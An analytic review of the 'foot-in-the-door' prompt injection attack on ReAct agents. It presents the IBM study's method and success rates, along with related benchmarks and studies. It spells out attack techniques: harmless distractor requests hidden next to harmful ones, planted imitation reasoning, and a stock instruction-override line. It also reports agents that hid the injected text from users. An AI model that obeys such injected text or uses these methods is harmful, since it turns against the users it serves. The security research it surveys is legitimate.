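# The Foot-in-the-Door Prompt Injection Attack on ReAct Agents

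## ReAct agents, indirect prompt injection and how the attack was tested

The foot-in-the-door attack is a form of prompt injection, which means steering an AI system by planting instructions in the text it reads. The attacker hides two requests in a web page, email or other document that an AI agent will read while working for a user. One request is harmless, such as simple addition, and the other is harmful, such as sending the user's passwords to a stranger. In *Breaking ReAct Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) tested agents built on four language models. The agents carried out the harmful request more often when a harmless one came with it, by an average of 34.5 percentage points. The attack's name comes from psychology, where a 1966 study found that people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one.

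Itay Nakash, George Kour, Guy Uziel and Ateret Anaby-Tavor of IBM Research made the attack public in an October 2024 preprint (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2024). The final version appeared in the Findings volume of NAACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference. The team planned to withhold its code until publication to give agent developers time to add defences. *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for a different technique, a chat jailbreak in which the user escalates from mild to harmful requests over many turns.

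### Thought, action, observation

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a search engine, an email account or a payment service. A surrounding program reads the model's output, runs whichever tool the output names, and adds the result to the model's next input. In *REACT*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) proposed that the model should also write out its reasoning between tool calls. In one of their tests, the model answered questions by searching Wikipedia, and before each search it wrote a line or two about what it still needed to find.

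A ReAct agent works in a cycle. The model writes a *thought*, which is reasoning in ordinary language, and then an *action*, which names a tool and gives its inputs. The program runs the tool and returns its output as an *observation*. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer for the user.

In Yao and colleagues' formal description, the agent at step *t* chooses an action *a*ₜ according to a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), where the context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ) is the record of all observations and actions so far. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language, and a thought is an element of *L*. A thought doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation. It is only added to the context, so that *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *â*ₜ), where *â*ₜ is the thought. The thought is then part of the input from which the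 model produces its next action, and the IBM team based its explanation of the attack on this property.

Developers still use the ReAct pattern, but agents now call tools differently. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes current versions in which the model emits a structured tool call through a dedicated interface, instead of writing a line of text for a program to parse, as older agents did. The result still enters the context as an observation.

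### Instructions from a stranger

The model receives the user's request and the tool's result as parts of one text, although different people may have written them. If the tool returns an email, the email's sender has written part of the agent's input.

Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an outsider with no access to the system could also attack it by placing instructions where the model would later retrieve them, such as in a public web page, an email or a code repository. They named this attack indirect prompt injection. When they tried it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser, instructions on the page affected the model even when the text was invisible to the user.

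A conventional program can prevent this sort of confusion by sending a database query in a form that guarantees nothing a customer typed will run as a command. In a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because a model treats all its input as one run of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The article gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model may act on that sentence as though the recruiter had written it. Developers can mark outside text as data or train models to give it less authority, but David C thinks these measures lower the risk and may never remove it.

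People have begun to try indirect prompt injection on the open web. Mascellino reported in July 2026 that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*).

### The GitHub issue

Nakash and colleagues illustrate their attack with a user who asks an agent to fix a bug on a WordPress website. To learn about the bug, the agent reads an issue (a bug report with its discussion) in the WordPress project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An attacker has already written in the issue, so the observation the agent gets back contains two requests unrelated to the bug, one to calculate 2+4 and one to send the administrator's credentials to the attacker.

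In a successful attack, the agent's next thought includes plans to carry out the attacker's requests. The agent calls the calculator and, after receiving the answer, sends the credentials, although the user asked for neither action.

The attacker has no use for the sum's answer, 6. The sum is there only to accompany the request for credentials, and the IBM team calls it a distractor. Without it, the issue would contain only the request for credentials, which is ordinary indirect prompt injection and the baseline in the team's experiments. Adding a distractor takes no technical skill, because the standard version of the attack just puts the harmless request before the harmful one.

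A GitHub issue is a realistic place for such text. *GitLost*, a 2026 Noma Security report by Levi, describes how an outsider could post a crafted issue in an organisation's public repository to get GitHub's own AI agent to leak data from the organisation's private ones.

### The InjecAgent benchmark

To measure how often agents fall for such requests, the IBM team started from the test cases in *INJECAGENT*, which Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) built at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign to test tool-using agents against indirect prompt injection. Zhan's team reviewed 330 tools from an earlier project and selected the 17 that return content an outsider could alter, such as product reviews, shared notes and emails. For each tool, GPT-4 drafted a user's request and a matching tool result with a blank in it, and the team corrected the drafts by hand. In one case the user asks for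 reviews of a dentist on a health app, and the blank is the text of a review.

One of 62 attacker instructions fills the blank. Thirty of them aim at direct harm, which takes a single tool call, such as transferring money, unlocking a front door or moving a batch of private files to an exposed folder. The other 32 aim at data theft, which takes two calls, one to fetch the user's private data and one to email it to the attacker. About 30% of the instructions that GPT-4 drafted lacked some detail that the tool required, and the Illinois team filled these in. Otherwise, an agent might have stopped to ask for the missing detail and appeared to resist the attack.

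Every user task meets every attacker instruction, which gives 1,054 cases.

| Type of attack | Attacker instructions | User tasks | Cases | What counts as success in InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 30 | 17 | 510 | The agent's next action is the harmful tool call |
| Data theft | 32 | 17 | 544 | The agent fetches the data, then sends it to the attacker |

Zhan and colleagues start each test partway through the task, assuming that the agent has already called the right tool. They give the model a record of that step, including a thought that GPT-3.5 wrote in advance and that is the same for every model tested. The record ends with the contaminated observation, and the model continues from there. For data theft, GPT-4 makes up a plausible result for the fetching tool so that the second call can follow. The tools are simulated, so an attack counts as successful if the model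 makes a tool call that would have done harm with a real tool.

Zhan and colleagues class an output as invalid if the model breaks the required format, repeats the user's tool call, or produces nothing of substance. Their main attack success rate is the share of successes among valid outputs only, on the grounds that invalid ones reflect a model's incompetence and not its resistance. Excluding invalid outputs can greatly raise the rate. An agent built on Llama2-70B obeyed the attacker in 86.9% of its valid outputs but in 39.2% of all its outputs, because fewer than half were valid.

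An attack can count as a failure even when the model does not detect it. Zhan and colleagues found that some agents identified the injected instruction as risky and declined to follow it, while others treated it as ordinary content and passed it on to the user. GPT-3.5, for example, reported a request to grant a stranger access to a smart lock as the text of a note about a budget.

Although the benchmark has 1,054 test cases, its variety is limited because they reuse the same 17 user tasks, and the task affects how often attacks succeed. Zhan and colleagues measured this association using Cramér's V, a statistic that runs from 0 (no association) to 1. For direct harm attacks, the association with success was 0.28 for the user task and 0.18 for the attacker instruction. Attacks worked better when the injected text was in a field that could hold almost any text, like the body of a tweet, than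 when it was in a narrow field, like the name of a calendar event.

InjecAgent also always places the attacker's text in the first tool result, which seems to favour the attacker. When Rashidi varied the text's position in a separate set of 20 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini followed the injected instructions in 12 of 20 trials at the first tool call, 4 of 20 at the second and 2 of 20 at the third. Most of the drop came from agents that finished the task before they reached the injected text.

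### What the IBM team changed

In the original benchmark, the blank holds only the attacker's instruction. Zhan and colleagues listed this as a limitation, since a real attacker might mix the instruction with innocent material. Nakash and colleagues added an innocent distractor request to the blank. They tried eight distractors, including the calculator, a currency converter, a timer, a character counter and a weather forecast. In some runs the agent had the tool the distractor required (a familiar distractor), and in others it did not (an unfamiliar one).

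The added request made the old scoring rule for direct harm unworkable. An agent that did the sum and then moved the money would have counted as resisting the attack, because its next action was a harmless calculation. The IBM team therefore let the agent continue after its first action. A script searched each output for a tool call, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a realistic result based on the tool's description and the agent's inputs. After an automatic format check, the agent received this result as its next observation. The attack succeeded if the agent at any point called the attacker's target tool with the inputs the attacker wanted, and failed if the agent worked properly but never made that call. As in InjecAgent, the main figures excluded invalid outputs, such as a call to a tool the agent did not have.

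The IBM figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones because the IBM study let the agent continue. For Mixtral-8x7B, the only model in both studies, Zhan and colleagues measured a success rate of 23.1% under baseline injection with direct harm, while Nakash and colleagues measured 30.3%. An agent that takes more steps has more chances to follow the injected instruction, which may explain part of the gap. This difference does not affect comparisons within the IBM study.

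Nakash and colleagues ran both types of attack but concentrated on the 510 direct harm cases, because a single harmful action is simpler to study and their computing resources were limited. The agents ran on Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B, Meta's Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which also simulated the tools. All four models are now old, and the attack's success rates on them may be a poor guide to newer models. In Rashidi's tests, Anthropic's newer Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the injected instruction, partly because it called tools less often and so did not always encounter the attacker's text.

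Nakash and colleagues used essentially the same long prompt as InjecAgent, which includes safety rules. Under these rules, an agent should watch for tool calls that could lose the user money or compromise their privacy, and should explain the risk and ask for the user's permission before making such a call. The agent is also instructed to work autonomously and turn to the user only when necessary. The success rates in the IBM study, including those for baseline injection, therefore come from agents that already had instructions to check with the user before doing anything dangerous.

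## How much a harmless request raises the attack's success

Despite those safety rules, the agents often carried out a harmful instruction injected on its own. Over the 510 direct harm cases, this baseline attack succeeded in an average of 41.9% of valid outputs across the four models. When Nakash and colleagues put a familiar distractor before the same instructions, the average rose to 76.4%.

| Injected text (direct harm) | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o-mini | Mean |
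|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline injection | 30.3 | 70.5 | 57.5 | 9.3 | 41.9 |
| Familiar distractor, mean of eight | 66.2 | 91.6 | 93.8 | 54.1 | 76.4 |
| Unfamiliar distractor, mean of eight | 37.0 | 67.7 | 54.2 | 29.0 | 47.0 |
| Calculator, familiar | 71.8 | 96.0 | 93.9 | 65.5 | 81.8 |
| Calculator, unfamiliar | 49.3 | 78.9 | 59.0 | 40.5 | 56.9 |

*Attack success rate, % of valid outputs.*

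GPT-4o-mini changed the most. It followed a lone harmful instruction in 9.3% of valid outputs, but with a familiar distractor the rate was 54.1%, nearly six times as high. Llama-3.1 had the smallest gain, 21.1 points, but it started at 70.5% and had little room to rise. The attack's failure rate among Llama-3.1's valid outputs fell from 29.5% to 8.4%.

The choice of harmless request made little difference as long as the agent had the right tool for it. All eight familiar distractors raised the attack's success rate above the baseline in all four models. Averaged over the models, the success rate ranged from 73.5% when the attacker asked for the current time to 82.1% when the attacker asked for a character count, and it was 81.8% with the calculator. Mixtral varied most, from 57.6% with a currency conversion to 79.5% with the character count.

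For data theft, the IBM team reported results only for the calculator request. It raised the mean success rate from 54.9% to 80.2%, a gain of 25.3 points. In the direct harm cases, the same request raised the rate by 39.9 points. More than half of the total gain in data theft came from GPT-4o-mini, whose rate rose from 25.6% to 80.4%. Mixtral's rate rose only from 49.0% to 54.8%.

Data theft had a higher baseline than direct harm, even though it takes an extra call. Zhan and colleagues had earlier seen the same pattern in most of their agents, and attributed this to the fetching step looking less harmful than an act such as transferring money. Agents that fetched the data then nearly always sent it. Their ReAct agent built on GPT-4 fetched the data in 32.7% of valid outputs and emailed it to the attacker in 97.7% of those cases.

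### Requests for a tool the agent does not have

Someone who plants text on a public web page usually can't know which tools a visiting agent will have. Nakash and colleagues at IBM therefore repeated the direct harm test with the distractor's tool missing from the agent's list. Their tables support a much weaker claim than the one they make, which is that the attack still works with somewhat less effect, a sign of its robustness.

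Across the eight unfamiliar distractors, the mean success rate was 47.0%, only 5.1 points above the baseline. Nearly all of that gain came from GPT-4o-mini, which rose from 9.3% to 29.0%. The other three models gained 0.2 points on average. Mixtral rose by 6.7 points, while Llama-3.1 and Llama-3 fell by 2.8 and 3.3 points. Those two drops are too small to suggest that an unfamiliar distractor protects an agent. Llama-3.1's baseline comes from about 260 valid outputs, so sampling error could move it five or six points either way.

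The paper's main text focuses on the unfamiliar calculator, citing its consistent results across models. The calculator also had the highest mean success rate of the eight requests, at 56.9%, which was 15 percentage points above the baseline. An unfamiliar character counter came close at 55.8%. The other six averaged 43.8%, less than two points above the baseline, and the two weather requests fell slightly below it. The 2024 preprint by Nakash and colleagues gives the calculator's gain as 15%, which matches the table if read as percentage points. The NAACL version gives 11.7%, but its table has the same figures, which do not yield that number.

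The scoring may explain why the calculator and the character counter stand out. If an agent responds to a weather request by calling a weather tool it lacks, its output is invalid and is excluded from the success rate. A language model can add two small numbers or count letters without a tool, and can then move on to the harmful request. This is a guess, because the team published valid rates only as averages over the eight tools.

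### Counting the invalid outputs

The rule about invalid outputs also affects the main comparison. The mean valid rate was 71.8% under baseline injection and 90.1% with a familiar distractor. For Llama-3.1, the rates were 51.2% and 88.8%, so its baseline figure leaves out almost half of its outputs. Nakash and colleagues nevertheless describe the valid rates as stable across their setups and the results as comparable.

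Multiplying the success rate among valid outputs by the valid rate gives the success rate among all outputs. For Llama-3.1 under baseline injection, this is 0.705 × 0.512, or about 36%. The last two columns below show the same calculation for each model. The distractor figures are approximate because each is the product of two averages over eight tools.

| Model | Valid, baseline | Valid, familiar distractor | Success among all outputs, baseline | Success among all outputs, familiar distractor |
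|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 78.2 | 81.7 | 23.7 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51.2 | 88.8 | 36.1 | 81.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 69.2 | 94.1 | 39.8 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.6 | 95.8 | 8.2 | 51.8 |
| Mean | 71.8 | 90.1 | 27.0 | 68.9 |

*Direct harm cases, %.*

Counted this way, a familiar distractor raises the mean success rate from about 27% to 69%, an increase of about 42 points, compared with the 34.5 that the IBM team reported. An invalid output can't transfer money or unlock a door, so this count is closer to the harm these agents would have done. The valid-only rate is a better guide for agents that rarely produce invalid outputs.

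Invalid outputs could also hide attacks that would have worked if the model had kept to the format. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every invalid baseline output would have been a success and every invalid output with a distractor a failure. The baseline mean would then be about 55%, still below the 69% for familiar distractors. The effect would survive in Mixtral, Llama-3 and GPT-4o-mini, but disappear in Llama-3.1, with 85% at baseline against 81% with a distractor. The assumption is far-fetched, but the size of the effect is least certain for Llama-3.1.

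Counting all outputs also changes the results for unfamiliar distractors. Their mean success rate is about 34%, some seven points above the baseline. Llama-3.1 gains about 13 points instead of losing 2.8, because its valid rate was 72.2% with an unfamiliar distractor and 51.2% without one. Llama-3 still falls below its baseline. In the data theft cases, the mean rises from about 42% to 73% of all outputs, and Mixtral's gain increases from 5.8 points to about 16.

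### First or last

In the standard attack, the harmless request comes first in the injected text, and the agent also carries it out first. Nakash and colleagues separated these two features, using a calculator request as a familiar distractor. They varied whether the request appeared before or after the harmful instruction in the text, and whether the agent was meant to carry it out before or after the harmful action, which gave four combinations.

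| Model | Baseline | First in text, done first | First in text, done last | Last in text, done first | Last in text, done last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 30.3 | 71.8 | 60.0 | 67.2 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.5 | 96.0 | 97.2 | 91.8 | 89.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 57.5 | 93.9 | 92.7 | 83.4 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.3 | 65.5 | 52.1 | 25.4 | 22.2 |

*Attack success rate in direct harm cases, % of valid outputs.*

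Putting the sum first in the text raised the success rate by 13.1 points on average, mostly because of GPT-4o-mini. Early placement was worth 35 points in that model and between 2 and 10 points in each of the others. The order of execution mattered less. Doing the sum first added 4.6 points on average, with gains of 8 or 9 points in Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini and less than one point in either Llama model. (These averages follow from the values in the table and agree with the preprint. The NAACL text gives 13.2 and 4.0.)

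The IBM team sees a parallel with the human foot-in-the-door effect, in which the small request has to come first. Yet a harmless sum that came last in both respects still raised the attack's success above the baseline in every model, by 12.9 points in GPT-4o-mini and by 30.5 in Mixtral. The average gain was about 22 points, more than half the gain from the standard order, even though the agent was supposed to take the harmful action before doing the sum.

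### Other agents and newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the distractor experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The evidence on other agents comes from studies of plain injection and related attacks.

Success rates may be lower elsewhere, partly because many agents now run on models fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of tool calls. Zhan and colleagues compared agents of this kind with ReAct-prompted agents. Over direct harm and data theft together, baseline injection succeeded in 23.6% of valid outputs for ReAct-prompted GPT-4 and 6.6% for fine-tuned GPT-4. For GPT-3.5 the rates were 23.7% and 3.8%. Adding a stock line that told the model to disregard its earlier instructions doubled the rate for ReAct-prompted GPT-4, to 47.0%, but raised the rate for fine-tuned GPT-4 only to 7.1%. The rate for fine-tuned GPT-3.5 rose to 8.4%. These were the only two fine-tuned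 agents in the study, and neither was tested with a distractor.

A structured tool-calling interface does not guarantee resistance, however. GPT-4o-mini used one in Rashidi's May 2026 tests of plain injection, and attacks at the first tool result still succeeded in 12 of 20 trials (60%, 95% confidence interval 39% to 78%). Even the lower end of that interval is far above the 9.3% that the IBM team measured for the same model without a distractor. Wording may explain some of the difference, since Rashidi's injections claimed urgency or authority, while InjecAgent's are plain requests. With neutral wording, Rashidi's successes fell to 5 of 20, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

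The same 20 attacks all failed against Claude Haiku 4.5. In nine scenarios it called no tool, and in the other eleven it called at least one but did not act on the injected instruction. Rashidi argues that Haiku's rate would rise towards GPT-4o-mini's if it had to use tools every time, but the eleven scenarios give little support for this. With zero successes in eleven trials, a 95% interval has an upper limit of only about 26%.

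A much larger test showed that Haiku is not immune to prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attempts against Haiku 4.5 succeeded 1.3% of the time. Across models, the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not comparable with the IBM ones, because they include people's early trial and error, and because a success usually also required the agent to hide its actions from the user.

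Results for other recent models vary widely. In *AgentDyn* (2026), three stock injection templates succeeded at most 5% of the time against GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), indirect attacks on agents handling legal filings and privileged emails succeeded 66.2% of the time against GPT-5.2 running on OpenAI's software for building agents, and 9.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 running on Anthropic's equivalent.

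A low success rate under plain injection is also poor evidence that a distractor would fail. In the IBM study, GPT-4o-mini had the lowest baseline success rate and the largest gain when a distractor was added. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, chaining a harmful shell command (an instruction typed to a computer's operating system) to a harmless one was the only strategy that ranked among the three most successful for more than one kind of agent. The contest had no matched attacks without the harmless command, so the size of its effect is unknown.

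In the closest test on 2026 agents, a website helps the agent, rather than making a harmless request, before asking it for something harmful. *The Long Con on the Web* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that the attack's success rate against OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.5, rose from 25.0% with no earlier help to 85.7% after five helpful steps.

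## Why the harmless request might work

Nakash and colleagues hypothesise that a ReAct agent judges whether a request is safe mainly while writing a thought, and that once a thought includes an action, the agent will probably take it without reconsidering. On this view, the harmless request works by helping the harmful one get into the thought. The agent reads both requests in a tool result, plans to handle both, and then treats the harmful one as part of its own plan.

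The team suggests that training may be partly responsible. Developers often fine-tune agents on records in which each thought leads to a matching action, so a model may learn to complete the pattern even after noticing a danger. The team didn't test this, but it saw agents express doubts in a thought and then carry out the harmful request anyway. In one thought, an agent notes that a laptop review contains an unusual request to do a calculation and grant access to a smart lock, then decides to start with the calculation. Such cases fit the claim that agents rarely reconsider a plan, and they suggest that the thought is a weak safety check, since the agents noticed the problem and acted anyway.

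### The psychology experiment behind the name

The comparison with human behaviour goes back to *Compliance without pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966), which reports two experiments in California. In the first, the researchers phoned women at home and asked a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later they phoned again with a much larger request, to let five or six men into the house for two hours to list all the household products. Of the women who had answered the soap questions, 52.8% agreed, compared with 22.2% of those who received only the large request.

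In the second experiment, the large request was to put a big, ugly road-safety sign on the front lawn. Only 16.7% of people agreed if nobody had approached them before, compared with 76.0% of those whom a different person had asked two weeks earlier to display a small road-safety sign. About 47% agreed when the small request had concerned another cause or another kind of task, such as signing a petition. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who do a small favour begin to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things.

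In the attack on agents, unlike in these experiments, both requests arrive in the same text, so the agent has not yet agreed to anything when it reads the harmful one. The requests are also unrelated, but this matters less because Freedman and Fraser found an effect even when both the cause and the task changed.

In people, the effect can reverse when the same person makes the second request immediately. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) made the larger request either immediately or two days later, through either the same person or a new one. Agreement rose above the control group's in three of the four combinations but fell below it when the same person asked again immediately, which is the combination closest to the attack on agents. The original result has also been hard to reproduce. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, a direct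 replication, found the technique effective in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and found no significant effect in either country in 2013. The psychology research therefore gives little support to any particular explanation of the attack.

### Planting a thought

To test their hypothesis, Nakash and colleagues wrote a thought for the agent and used a script to insert it right after the contaminated tool result. The agent then continued from that thought. The team calls this thought injection. An outside attacker can't normally write the agent's thoughts, so the experiment shows more about how the agent works than about what an attacker could do.

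The distractor was always a familiar calculator request. In one version, the planted thought announced the harmful action, and also the sum if the tool result contained one. In the other, the thought mentioned only the sum, although the tool result still contained both requests.

| Condition (direct harm) | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o-mini | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
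| Baseline injection | 30.3 | 70.5 | 57.5 | 9.3 | 41.9 |
| Distractor, no planted thought | 71.8 | 96.0 | 93.9 | 65.5 | 81.8 |
| Harmful thought, no distractor | 98.3 | 77.6 | 79.7 | 95.4 | 87.8 |
| Harmful thought and distractor | 99.2 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 95.4 | 97.1 |
| Harmless thought and distractor | 96.4 | 96.5 | 95.9 | 83.3 | 93.0 |

*Attack success rate, % of valid outputs.*

The results for GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral support the hypothesis most clearly. When the thought already contained the harmful action, the attack success rate rose from 9.3% to 95.4% for GPT-4o-mini and from 30.3% to 98.3% for Mixtral. Their resistance to the instruction must therefore have occurred mostly before the action, as the hypothesis implies.

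This result is less surprising than it might appear, because thoughts in ReAct are meant to guide the next action. An agent that ignored them would perform poorly. The tool result also contained the harmful instruction in every run, so the models never had to act on the planted thought alone.

The harmless thought comes closer to testing the foot-in-the-door idea, because the agent begins with the sum and still has to decide on the harmful action later. Adding the thought raised the mean success rate from 81.8% with the distractor alone to 93.0%. Mixtral gained 24.6 points and GPT-4o-mini 17.8, while the two Llama models had little room to improve because they were already close to 100%. Nakash and colleagues conclude that starting on the harmless task makes the agent less suspicious of what follows. Another possibility is that once the agent accepts one instruction from a tool result, it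 treats tool results as a legitimate source of instructions. It would then obey the next one for the same reason, without gradually becoming less suspicious.

### Results that fit the hypothesis badly

Nakash and colleagues write that a planted harmful thought gave success rates above 83% without a distractor, but their table shows 77.6% for Llama-3.1 and 79.7% for Llama-3. The distractor without a planted thought had much higher success rates in the same models, 96.0% and 93.9%. If a distractor worked only by getting the harmful action into the thought, putting it there directly should have worked at least as well. Adding the distractor to the planted thought raised success by 19.4 points in Llama-3.1 and 17.0 in Llama-3, so the distractor must have had some other effect on these models.

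Part of the gap could come from how the team ran and scored the experiment. Llama-3.1 produced a valid output in only about half of the baseline cases, and the team doesn't report how often outputs were valid in the thought-injection runs. The team also gives the wording of the planted thought only for the case with two requests. The thought that named a single harmful action may have been less natural than that one, or less effective for some other reason.

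In the data theft cases, a planted harmful thought with a distractor again gave a high mean success rate, 95.4%, but a planted harmless thought lowered the mean from 80.2% to 76.2%. Llama-3.1 accounts for the whole drop. Its success rate fell from 91.5% to 65.0%, below the 73.6% it reached under baseline injection. The other three models' rates rose by 2 to 5 points. Nakash and colleagues describe the trends in data theft as similar to those in direct harm and do not discuss this result.

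One possible reason is that Llama-3.1 already planned to fetch the data and send it when it wrote its own thought, and a planted thought about the sum would have replaced that plan. This explanation would support the claim that plans in thoughts drive actions, but it would count against the idea that a small harmless step makes the harmful one easier.

A more direct test would be to count how often the agents' thoughts included the harmful action, with and without a distractor. If the hypothesis is right, a distractor should make this more frequent, and the increase should account for the extra attacks that succeed. The team already had the outputs needed for this count but published only examples.

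### Other explanations and missing controls

The attack's success rate still rose by about 22 percentage points when the harmless request, a sum, came last in the text and was meant to be done last. Prior commitment alone does not predict this, because the agent had not yet done the sum when it took the harmful action. The hypothesis about thoughts explains the result better, since a single thought can contain both requests in either order.

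The harmless request might also help simply because it adds words. A harmful instruction on its own is conspicuous in a product review, and any extra text around it could make it less so. Researchers could test this by replacing the sum with a neutral sentence of the same length that asks for nothing, but Nakash and colleagues report no such control.

The closest substitute is the unfamiliar distractor, a harmless request the agent has no tool for. It adds the same kind of text as a familiar distractor but raised the mean success rate far less. Excluding invalid outputs doesn't explain the difference, because even if every invalid output in the unfamiliar runs had ended in the harmful action, the success rate among all outputs would have been about 60%, compared with 69% for familiar distractors. The extra text therefore can't account for the whole effect, and it matters whether the agent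 has a tool for the harmless task. But in GPT-4o-mini the extra text may account for much of the effect, because the success rate tripled even without the tools.

A comparison with other additions to the injected text would also have helped. The IBM team does not report testing the common line that tells an agent to ignore earlier instructions, which doubled the success rate against ReAct-prompted GPT-4 in Zhan and colleagues' study. Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether a harmless request is especially effective or is one of many additions that would have made the bare injected instruction more successful.

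### Small requests in chat

Studies of chatbots offer some evidence that language models respond to a small request much as people do. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tried seven persuasion techniques on GPT-4o-mini, the model that showed the largest gain from a distractor in the IBM study. The model called the user a jerk 19% of the time when asked outright, and every time when it had first agreed to use a milder insult.

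In a later, larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2026), the team asked three reasoning models how to make regulated substances. These models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, work through a problem in writing before they answer. Compliance averaged 47% when the request came alone and 83% when the model had first answered an easier question of the same kind. The models sometimes recognised a persuasion attempt in their written reasoning, but all seven persuasion techniques still raised compliance on average.

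These conversations differ from the attack on agents in three ways. The user, whom the model is supposed to help, made both requests. The model had also answered the first request before it received the second. Finally, the first request was a milder version of the second, so answering it set a precedent, whereas doing arithmetic sets no precedent for transferring money in the attack on agents.

A harmless first question had the opposite effect in one experiment. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, mainly studied smaller requests made after a model refuses a large one. As a control, some users first asked a neutral factual question, which the model answered, and then asked for a negative verdict on a real institution, which models often refuse. Answering the neutral question first lowered compliance in all nine models, by 17.8 percentage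 points overall. The nine included all three models from the *PNAS* study. Compliance fell from 29.8% to 0.3% for Haiku 4.5 and from 46.0% to 11.5% for GPT-5 mini.

Unlike an attacker's sum, Jordan's neutral question was on the same topic as the request that followed. If doing something harmless made language models generally more compliant, answering that question should have raised compliance too. The distractor effect in agents probably depends on something these chats lacked, such as both requests arriving in one text or the agent planning several actions at once.

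### Text that sounds like the user or the model

Another explanation is based on *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), which argues that models judge who wrote a piece of text more by how it sounds than by the markers around it. Chat systems use these markers to separate the user's messages, the model's reasoning and tool results, and developers train models to give each kind of text a different authority.

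To measure this, they wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. For each token *t*, the classifier gives a probability *P*(user | *h*ₜ), which the team calls "Userness", where *h*ₜ is the model's internal state at that token. Across four open-weight models, text written in the style of a user had an average Userness of 76% to 88% even when the markers labelled it as a tool result.

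Userness also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Ye and colleagues gave an agent web pages to summarise, each containing the same hidden command to send out a private file. They varied the words around the command, for example by stating that it came from the user, and sampled 1,000 attempts. In the group with the lowest Userness, 2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 70% in the group with the highest.

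A harmless request might raise Userness, because requests for sums and currency conversions are common from users but not in product reviews. The IBM agents may have been especially prone to mistaking a tool result for a user's message, since their prompt presented past thoughts, actions and tool results as one block of labelled plain text. However, Ye and colleagues did not test a distractor, and their explanation has the same difficulty with unfamiliar tools, because a request for a sum sounds equally like a user's whether or not the agent has a calculator.

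Their other experiments, which are more relevant to planted thoughts, added invented reasoning in the target model's style to the text that an attacker controls. In the web page task, the command alone succeeded 26% of the time against one model and at most 2% against each of the others. With the invented reasoning, it succeeded 56% to 70% of the time. In chat, absurd reasons worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% versus 63%). When the team rephrased the reasoning to keep the argument but not the model's style, success fell from 61% to 10%. These results support the IBM team's view that models barely check what they process as their own thoughts. They also show that an attacker may not need access to the place where the agent writes its thoughts.

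In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) at the University of Texas at Austin tested this on agents that run in a ReAct-style loop. They credit the IBM paper with the term "thought injection". They asked each agent to summarise a business document containing hidden text meant to make the agent either give an outside machine control of its computer or add a backdoor (a hidden way in) to shared code. They ran each combination of model, task and hidden text 50 times and checked every transcript by hand.

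Ordinary injected instructions failed in all 400 runs. Imitation thoughts written in the target model's style and marked as reasoning succeeded against MiniMax-M2.5 in 42% of runs for the first task and 50% for the second. Against GLM-5.2, no version succeeded in more than 16% of runs. In about 70% of the runs with these imitation thoughts, MiniMax's final answer did not mention the hidden text, so a user who read only that answer would often have had no warning.

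The markers mattered more here than Ye and colleagues' work would suggest. Without them, the same text succeeded against MiniMax in only 8% and 10% of runs. Style may also explain less of the success than it seems to, because the imitation thoughts came from the target model's own record of carrying out the harmful task, and so contained a workable plan as well as a familiar style. Illendula and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the two. The IBM team planted the same stock sentence as a thought in all four models. In Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini, it still led to the harmful action more than 95% of the time, which suggests that its position in the agent's record was enough for those older models, whatever its style.

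## Three reflection defences and their costs

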